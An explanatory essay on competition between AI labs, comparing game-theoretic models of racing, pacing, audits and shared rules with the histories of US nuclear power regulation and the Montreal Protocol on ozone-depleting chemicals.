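The common rule nearly halts research. Labs still finish because their computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold by month 69, so 0.06% of it is more than they had in total at the start. A government that could not hold research down for nearly six years would get less. A year's delay removes only 28 of the 69 percentage points.

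Removing the contest lowers the risk in the table from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each lab count the whole hazard of its own research lowers it to 33%. Either change helps a lot because the two forces, the contest and the uncounted hazard, multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. If we average over the order in which the two forces are removed, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference between the risk with both forces and the risk with neither.

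Adding labs raises the threshold for delay from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, assuming the same total hazard is divided among more labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources instead of each bringing its own. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. They also find that, above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out. *Strategic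 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and proposes private liability as a deterrent. Nobody could sue after an existential disaster, so the firm would presumably have to pay in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

Merging labs until only one or two remain may reduce the dangers of competition but add to the danger of centralised power, which these models mostly leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who put both competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. These are opinions, and "catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is far milder than Gan's catastrophe.

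In Gan's model, a single lab that cuts its research to 0.06% lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound every lab. The other two labs cut theirs from 50% to 35%, partly because the race for the prize is less close. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. The results disagree because of the prize. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's assumed prize is exactly at the point between these two responses, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

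Audits have a different limitation, which is that labs can respond to them by moving faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would still gain as much from arriving early, and because haste would be less dangerous, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to about 54%, a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves through near-total restraint. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

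Gan's most surprising remedy is open publication. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three. The labs would then choose to slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs would delay publication or withhold some findings, and either would partly restore the race. The calculation also counts only loss of control, so it omits the risk that people could use the published findings to do harm.

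### How far to trust these numbers

The direction of the result is more robust than its size because it follows from the algebra, whatever the numbers. A lab that bears part of the hazard and competes for a prize will always require a larger safety gain to justify a month of delay than a common rule would. But if delay brought no new safety knowledge, it would only prolong exposure to the danger, and in Gan's model a common rule would not slow anyone down.

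Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ, the unmeasured strength of the contest, to produce that figure. At that speed V is 8.3%, and discounting and the externality account for only 0.75%, so the rest has to come from the contest. Labs might also race because they think the danger is small, or because earlier products bring in revenue, which the model leaves out. If so, the calculation overstates the contest's effect on speed.

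The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the figure is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the externality. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality alone would make labs go faster than that. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%. Gan replies that a model that assumes a fast takeoff should start from a higher figure, which is reasonable but still open to considerable dispute.

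The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a lab can reduce its exposure by rushing through, and racing at half speed is no longer any lab's best choice. If κ stays at 0.075, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95%. The fit therefore fails for part of the range of the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period, which run from 9 to 18 months.

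Finally, the model's three labs are all in one country. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, Gan adds a foreign follower that keeps racing. One form of domestic pacing lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 99% to only 90% in that case, or to 35% if the follower picks up some of the leaders' safety knowledge.

### When rivals can pace themselves

In Gan's model, labs set their speed once and can't respond if a rival breaks its word, so a voluntary pledge on speed collapses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Racing" means developing at top speed. "Pacing" means that the leader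 waits for its rival to catch up, and both then advance no faster than safety does.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and a firm that paces progresses at half of top speed. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace. A hazard below 0.5 therefore isn't worth avoiding, and pacing can't last. If a rival races regardless, slowing down lowers a firm's profit growth by 1, because the firm gives up half of its own progress. If the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable.

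At hazards between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can sustain itself, and the firms' expectations of each other decide which one they get. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Because each firm's best choice depends on what the other does, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma framing on similar grounds, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and so may not serve a racer's own interest.

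In the middle range, the threat of setting off a race keeps firms from cheating on pacing, but only if they can detect each other's cheating. If firms can see only each other's released models, one that cheats can build a lead in secret and keep it after being discovered. Pacing then survives only if the lag between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, could remove the lag. Knowledge of rivals therefore reduces the danger here, although it raised the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, because firms that interact repeatedly can use it to enforce an agreement. The teams in the older model moved only once, so they could use it only to decide how many corners to cut.

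These results cover two firms, and a third might make it harder to tell who cheated or to agree on a response. They also assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, since waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

### Cooperation, and a race to the top

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, but that the companies could cooperate to avoid this. They wrote that rivals are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less if the other side defects, gain less by defecting themselves, and lose more if everyone defects. Joint safety research and more outside oversight could make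 cooperation more likely.

Sharing the winnings would reduce the gain from defecting. In Gan's model, cutting the prize's share of industry value from a half to a quarter would lower the risk from 75% to about 49%, even with no rule on speed. To lower it further, firms would have to sustain pacing. They would need to believe that the hazard to their own profits outweighs the growth they give up, expect their rivals to reciprocate, and be able to detect cheating before it produced a lasting lead. The law would also have to allow such cooperation, and competition authorities are wary of rivals who agree to hold back a product. Gan separates agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, but the paper doesn't show that exempting the first kind would be harmless.

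Dario Amodei has argued that competition can instead improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, when one company adopts a good safety practice, talented researchers and customers prefer that company, and its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing them. The companies don't need to reach an agreement, and the first company's advantage disappears as the others catch up, as intended.

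Market rewards for caution could outweigh the prize for winning the race if they were about as strong as the rewards for speed. In Gan's three-lab example, a lab would choose the common-rule pace by itself only if each month of delay brought it extra business or talent worth about 2.7% of its total expected earnings. Over a year, that comes to more than a third. Some customers may pay such a premium for a product that doesn't leak their data or give dangerous medical advice. They have much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would fall on everyone, and they can't easily see what a lab does before release.

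The market may also reward safety work without rewarding delay. A lab could then publish more safety research, hire more safety staff and develop just as fast. In the model this has the same effect as the audits. If imitation brought all three labs up to 25% safety research, the risk would drop by about 21 percentage points and the race would speed up. That reduction is worth having, and this is probably the best case for the Race to the Top as a substitute for a rule. Amodei doesn't seem to regard it as sufficient, since in September 2026 he called for slowing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

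Researchers may put more pressure on a lab to be safe than customers do. Researchers can see inside the company, and they are scarce enough that losing them would slow a careless lab down, offsetting some of the time it saved by rushing. For this to outweigh the reward for winning the race, many of the best researchers would have to be willing to leave or refuse an offer over safety. But many of them own shares in their employer, and those shares are worth most if it wins.

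## Nuclear power in the United States: large plants ordered before small ones had been tested in use

In the early 1960s General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse were competing to lead the American reactor market, but hardly any utility wanted to buy a reactor because coal was cheap. GE responded with the turnkey contract, which Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, dates to 1963. GE would design and build the whole plant for a fixed price, and the customer only had to "turn the key".

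In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a plant of this kind at Oyster Creek. GE guaranteed 540 megawatts and designed the plant for up to 670, while the largest American power reactors then running produced 200 to 275. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such contracts as loss leaders. According to *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, a blog post by the nuclear power advocate Devanney, the price was about $60 million, and critics put GE's real cost as high as $90 million. Devanney thinks the manufacturers accepted losses to win profitable fuel contracts later. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports that people doubted the Oyster Creek figures from the start, and that the manufacturers later admitted shading their prices.

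Westinghouse made similar offers, and construction of fourteen turnkey plants began between 1965 and 1968. Losses then led the manufacturers to stop offering fixed prices, but utilities still ordered about twenty reactors in 1966 and about thirty in 1967. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chose units of more than 1,000 megawatts in 1966. Utilities had ordered more than sixty other reactors by the time Oyster Creek first produced power in 1969. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 222,000 megawatts of orders in the twelve years after the first private order, of which utilities built less than half.

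Utilities had reasons to hurry. Demand for electricity was growing by 7% a year, and they expected larger plants to produce cheaper power. They also carried only part of the risk. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, points out that state regulators let utilities recover construction costs from their customers, and that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability for an accident. Like the firm in the two-period example, a utility could act sensibly by its own standards and still build too soon.

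### Licences for plants that existed only on paper

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, licensed plants in two steps. It granted a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then an operating licence once the plant was complete. A utility could therefore start building while safety questions were still open, on the understanding that engineers would answer them during construction.

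Some of those questions came from the size of the new plants. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and in a small plant a strong containment building could probably hold the radioactive material if cooling failed. By 1966 the AEC's advisers were worried that a molten core from one of the new large reactors might break through the building. Experience with small reactors couldn't reveal this hazard, because it appeared only at larger scale. Safety then depended on emergency pumps that would flood the core, and nobody had tried them at full scale. When small tests in Idaho went badly in 1970 and 1971, the AEC issued interim requirements and held long hearings. By the time it adopted stricter requirements at the end of 1973, dozens of large plants were already running or under construction.

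Operating experience led to more changes. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks when it set fire to insulation, and the fire burned through cables that controlled safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year, later required better fire protection and separation of cables. A change like this costs little during design, but at a half-built plant crews may have to tear out finished work while interest builds up on the loans.

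### How much of the cost came from regulation

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, blamed rising plant costs mainly on the regulator. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) he estimated that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant after allowing for inflation, and that typical construction time had grown from seven years in 1971 to twelve in 1980. He wrote that the steel needed for a plant of the same output rose by 41% during the 1970s, and the piping by 50%. His best example is Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, which paid $146 per kilowatt for reactors it finished in 1970–71 and $1,880 for reactors it finished in 1985–87. General inflation explains less than a factor of three of that increase, and a change of owner can't explain any of it because the same utility owned both sets of reactors. But the early reactors were turnkey plants, which GE probably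 sold at a loss, so the comparison starts from an artificially low price.

Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of nuclear power, also thought that regulation had raised costs. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), he found that the real cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He argued that the regulator had to keep tightening its rules because a larger fleet would have more accidents unless each reactor became safer. Cohen and Komanoff disagree more about whether the country needed the rules than about whether they were expensive.

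Other evidence points to causes other than the rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. Rules that changed during construction may have caused some of those costs, so the finding doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) noted in the 1980s that some plants were financial disasters while others produced reliable, cheap electricity. All of them had the same federal regulator, so management must have mattered a good deal.

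Nobody has convincingly shown how much of the damage regulation caused. Its share was probably large, but much of the damage arose because utilities had committed to dozens of large plants before they could learn anything from the first one. Each new lesson therefore meant altering many plants under construction at once.

### Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the new Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at low power when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. One instrument indicated that the reactor had too much water, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes one of them, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening, and the crew closed a backup valve. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* credits him with keeping what could have been a multi-billion-dollar accident to a minor event.

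Two engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote memos urging the company to tell all its customers not to cut back the pumps too early, and one warned that the same mistake at higher power could damage the fuel. A colleague raised a technical objection, nobody resolved it, and the company didn't send the instruction. An NRC inspector who had been pressing similar concerns for months finally met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

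Six days later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a nearly identical reactor running close to full power. The operators misread the water level in the same way and cut back the pumps. No one closed the backup valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radioactive material, and people nearby received small doses.

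President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the 1977 incident had foreshadowed the accident. It blamed a serious lack of communication within and among the companies, and a similar problem at the NRC. One crew had learned from the incident, but no organisation made sure that the lesson reached other crews.

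### Rivals who inspect each other

Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do that job. INPO collects reports of faults and near misses and sends the lessons to every plant. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. They score the plant from 1 to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the result in person, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

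*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, describes how INPO's president also showed the ratings to the assembled chief executives each year. An executive with a poor plant had to face peers who had seen its rating. If embarrassment isn't enough, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last step, suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make insurance harder to get. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants, can read the inspection reports.

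Utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant would affect them all. Three Mile Island had shown that one badly run plant could turn the public against the whole industry. Price-Anderson also requires every reactor operator to contribute if the cost of an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the plant owner's liability cover. The labs in Gan's model share a hazard too, but they compete for a prize. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they could help a neighbour run its reactor better without losing customers.

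In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and its work was not the only cause of the improvement. The NRC had also tightened its requirements for training and control rooms, operators had gained experience, and companies that ran reactors well had bought plants from companies that didn't.

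The system can also be slow. INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, in December 1984, and an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology*. The plant kept running until the NRC shut it down in 1987. Peer pressure seems to have worked better when backed by a regulator that could close a plant. But INPO and the NRC both missed serious corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold the pressure.

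INPO's reports on individual plants are confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* expressed doubt that INPO's model would transfer to offshore drilling, because that industry has more companies, which use more varied technology, guard trade secrets and face competition law if they act together. Several of these objections also apply to proposals for an industry-run AI regulator.

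### Did the regulator over-correct?

Critics of the NRC argue that it responded to Three Mile Island by making nuclear power safe but unaffordable. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says that only two reactors came into operation under the previous licensing process in nearly forty years. At the signing of new executive orders in 2025, Joe Dominguez, the head of the largest American nuclear operator, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The critics also have a good argument about externalities. Not building a reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but for decades the alternative was often a coal plant, whose soot harmed people every day. A regulator responsible only for reactor accidents has little reason to count deaths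 from that soot.

The timing doesn't fit the accusation very well, though. Orders peaked at about forty in 1973 and fell to four in 1975, four years before the accident. What Is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* notes that growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply and interest rates were high. Utilities later canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

More recent experience also suggests that licensing isn't the main obstacle to building reactors. From 2012 the NRC issued combined construction and operating licences for fourteen large reactors, but utilities completed only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. Those two were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, even though the NRC had approved the design and issued the licences before the main construction began. Cheap natural gas made most of the others unattractive. The rules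 after 1979 probably did make plants more expensive than necessary, but looser rules alone would not have revived the boom.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the timetable as nine months for the proposed rules and eighteen for the final ones, due by 23 November 2026. The order also gives the NRC eighteen months to decide on a new reactor and twelve to decide on the continued operation of an existing one. Approvals had previously taken several years.

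In March 2026 officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but most of the proposals were already late and came out between March and September. Dates in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) show that, as of 1 September, the NRC expected to finish 15 of 28 rulemakings in 2027, including the main rules on reactor licensing, radiation protection and microreactors. Two weeks later the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the work would continue "well into next year" (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

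Several rules came out in the last weeks before the deadline. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes one, published on 3 November, that sets strict deadlines for hearings on contested licences. The NRC dropped two of its harsher proposals, including limits on who may represent objectors. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that on the deadline day the NRC published guidance for designs that the energy or defence departments have already authorised. Even with the overrun, this is fast compared with an earlier licensing rule for advanced reactors, which Congress requested in 2019 and the NRC finished in March 2026.

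The new approach corrects one mistake of the 1960s, ordering large plants before small ones had been tested in use. Under a companion rule, applicants can reuse test results from government demonstration reactors, which gives developers a reason to build and run a small reactor before selling many copies. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports the objection that this could weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replies that it will still review each design independently and that its safety requirements stay the same.

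It is less clear how the NRC will keep learning. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, has reviewed the agency's safety research every three years and has been able to recommend new rules and get an answer within ninety days. A rule published on 17 November ends both practices from February 2027 unless serious objections arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The commission can still ask the committee for a particular study. In the five American programmes of planned adaptation, by contrast, separate assessors routinely examined the evidence.

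The NRC is also losing experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC won't approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline.

Nieh justifies fewer inspections partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. But Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in the Department of Energy's reactor pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee microreactors. Some may join later, since most are years from selling electricity and insurers look at INPO's standards.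 Until they do, the NRC would be relying on industry self-policing that does not include the least experienced companies.

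## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a treaty that tightened while states and firms competed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, very stable gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s. They had been on sale for about forty years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Once the gases escape, they last for decades and nobody can recover them.

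The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community, home to the main rival producers, settled for a 30% cut in spray-can use and a loose cap on factory capacity. Other uses kept growing everywhere. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring (NASA, *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, 2026). Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) two years later, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would tie the Antarctic hole to CFCs.

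### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The first targets were modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their use of three halons, gases used to fight fires. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years.

The negotiators made other concessions to get signatures. Producers could exceed their limit by up to 15% of 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. Another clause, which suited the Soviet Union and its five-year plan, let a country count factories it was already building. But under the original *Montreal Protocol*, the 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the voting parties, with at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that changed its mind therefore needed a large coalition to stop the cut.

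Even with perfect compliance, a 50% cut would have let chlorine in the upper atmosphere keep rising. The treaty worked because the parties later tightened it. The table lists the main steps, with dates for richer countries unless otherwise noted.

| Meeting | Change | Route |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 instead of falling or freezing | Adjustment |
| London, 1990 | More CFCs and two industrial solvents added; fund for developing countries | Amendment |
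| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs brought forward to 1996, halons to 1994 | Adjustment |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide added | Amendment |
| Montreal, 2007 | Near-total end of HCFCs in developing countries brought forward from 2040 to 2030 | Adjustment |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs added, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | Amendment |

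An adjustment changes the limits or dates for a chemical that the treaty already covers. Someone has to propose it at least six months before a meeting, and the parties must try for consensus, but the *Montreal Protocol* allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without ratification by any parliament. The London adjustments of June 1990 were in force by March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and those of December 1995 also took about eight months. Some adjustments are tiny, such as the 1995 change from "three point one" to "two point eight" in the formula that limits HCFCs.

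The voting rule also had to change before developing countries would trust it. The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of world consumption, which gave the big industrial users most of the power. A 1990 amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. Either group can now block an adjustment, though the parties have always reached consensus.

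Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This is far slower than tightening an existing rule, which the parties could do in months. Governments first proposed controlling HFCs, whose use had grown as a side effect of the treaty's earlier controls, in 2009. They agreed to do so in 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019. By 2025, 164 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization.

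### Who supplies the evidence

The treaty requires an assessment at least every four years, and adjustments have to be based on it. One standing panel covers the science of the atmosphere, a second the effects on health and the environment, and a third the technology and economics of replacing each chemical. The third panel draws many of its members from the industries that use the chemicals. That creates a conflict of interest, but these members also knew which substitutes worked, and governments found it easier to set an early phase-out date when people in the industry said it was feasible.

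This is close to planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues defined it, because a regular programme produces evidence and people other than the assessors make the decisions. It has also kept to its calendar better than the EPA's soot reviews. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, published a timetable for the 2026 edition that scheduled second drafts for January, outside review for April, a final meeting in Geneva for July and the full report for 31 December. The parties don't have to revise anything when an assessment arrives, but they meet every year, so a new finding soon reaches people who can act on it.

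### Why DuPont changed sides

Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and no law required anyone to buy them.

By 1986 an environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the EPA towards new limits on CFCs, and DuPont came out in support of international ones. A US law alone would have shifted business to ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. International limits would bind those firms too, and would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont's large laboratories left it well placed to supply. Commercial interest probably explains DuPont's shift better than precaution. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic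 cuts. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont's rivals responded to the same incentives. A producer that had invested in substitutes would face years of competition from cheap CFCs if the phase-out was slow, so it had reason to welcome an earlier deadline.

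### Turning free-riding into a reason to join

Companies in member countries still had to worry that production would move to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call leakage. Members would then bear the cost of the cuts, and the ozone layer would gain little. The treaty therefore required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later to ban exports to them and trade with them in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits.

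Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that these trade measures changed the kind of problem countries faced. In an invented example without trade measures, ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A country that cuts loses 3 points, but its cut gives every country, itself included, 1 point. If all ten cut, each ends up with 7 points. If one drops out, it keeps the 3 points and misses only 1, so it ends up with 9. A country is 2 points better off not cutting, however many others cut, so nobody cuts and everyone gets 0.

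Now suppose the countries that cut refuse to trade with those that don't, and each side loses 0.5 for every broken trading link. A country that stays out while the other nine cut loses 4.5 in trade, so it ends up with 4.5 instead of 9. It would do better to join and get 7. But a country that joined alone would end up with −6.5. A country does better by joining only when at least seven of the other nine are already in.

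The temptation to free-ride has become a coordination problem, in which each country wants to do what most of the others do. The treaty's drafters delayed its start until at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so that no country risked being bound alongside only a few others.

Linking trade to a treaty doesn't always work. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared good produces a coordination game "at best". If each broken link in the example reduced a country's payoff by only 0.1, staying out would again be better than joining. Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though they lose trade too. Barrett argues that members had a reason to enforce the CFC trade ban because it protected their own industries from being undercut. Another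 theoretical paper, *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, warns that sanctions can impede cooperation by making it cheaper for a keen country to act alone, because others may then leave the work to it.

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, and both expected to make many more refrigerators. They had done little to cause the damage, so threats alone would have been a poor way to recruit them. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

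The fund remains central to the bargain, but it is shrinking. At Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $335 million is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the previous round was a record $965 million and cites a campaign group's estimate that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

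### Did cheap substitutes do most of the work?

The main objection to Barrett's account is that countries had little to gain from free-riding. Before the United States ratified the treaty, the EPA estimated that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. These estimates run far into the next century and depend on the value placed on a life, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the United States hardly needed a threat to join. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required at the time, which suggests that the treaty partly formalized cuts they were ready to make anyway.

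Some substitutes were also cheap, sometimes cheaper than CFCs. Spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbon gases, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

But this objection assumes that the substitutes were already available, when the expectation of a common rule helped to make them cheap. DuPont had abandoned its search for substitutes when it saw no prospect of regulation, and the cuts that Murdoch and Sandler observed came while firms expected a treaty or already had one.

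The effect of the trade ban is harder to judge because so few countries stayed out of the treaty long enough to be affected by it. The threat may have persuaded them to join, or they might have joined without it. Taiwan provides a small piece of evidence that the ban mattered. It could not join a United Nations treaty but followed the limits anyway, apparently to protect its exports. Low costs and large domestic benefits seem to explain why the rich countries moved first. The trade ban and the fund do more to explain why nearly everyone else followed and why production didn't move elsewhere.

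### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 no country was supposed to be making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, for any use the treaty restricts. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. Old foam was unlikely to explain the increase, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

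Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas because it was cheaper. A study led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol then traced the emissions using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which had recorded spikes when the wind blew from China. The team ran weather models backwards and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and nobody has located all of the rest.

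China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites, though it disputed the scale of the problem. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. Some of the illegal gas is now trapped in foam and may still cause damage. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Montzka said that nobody knew how much gas the foam held, but that a large amount could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years.

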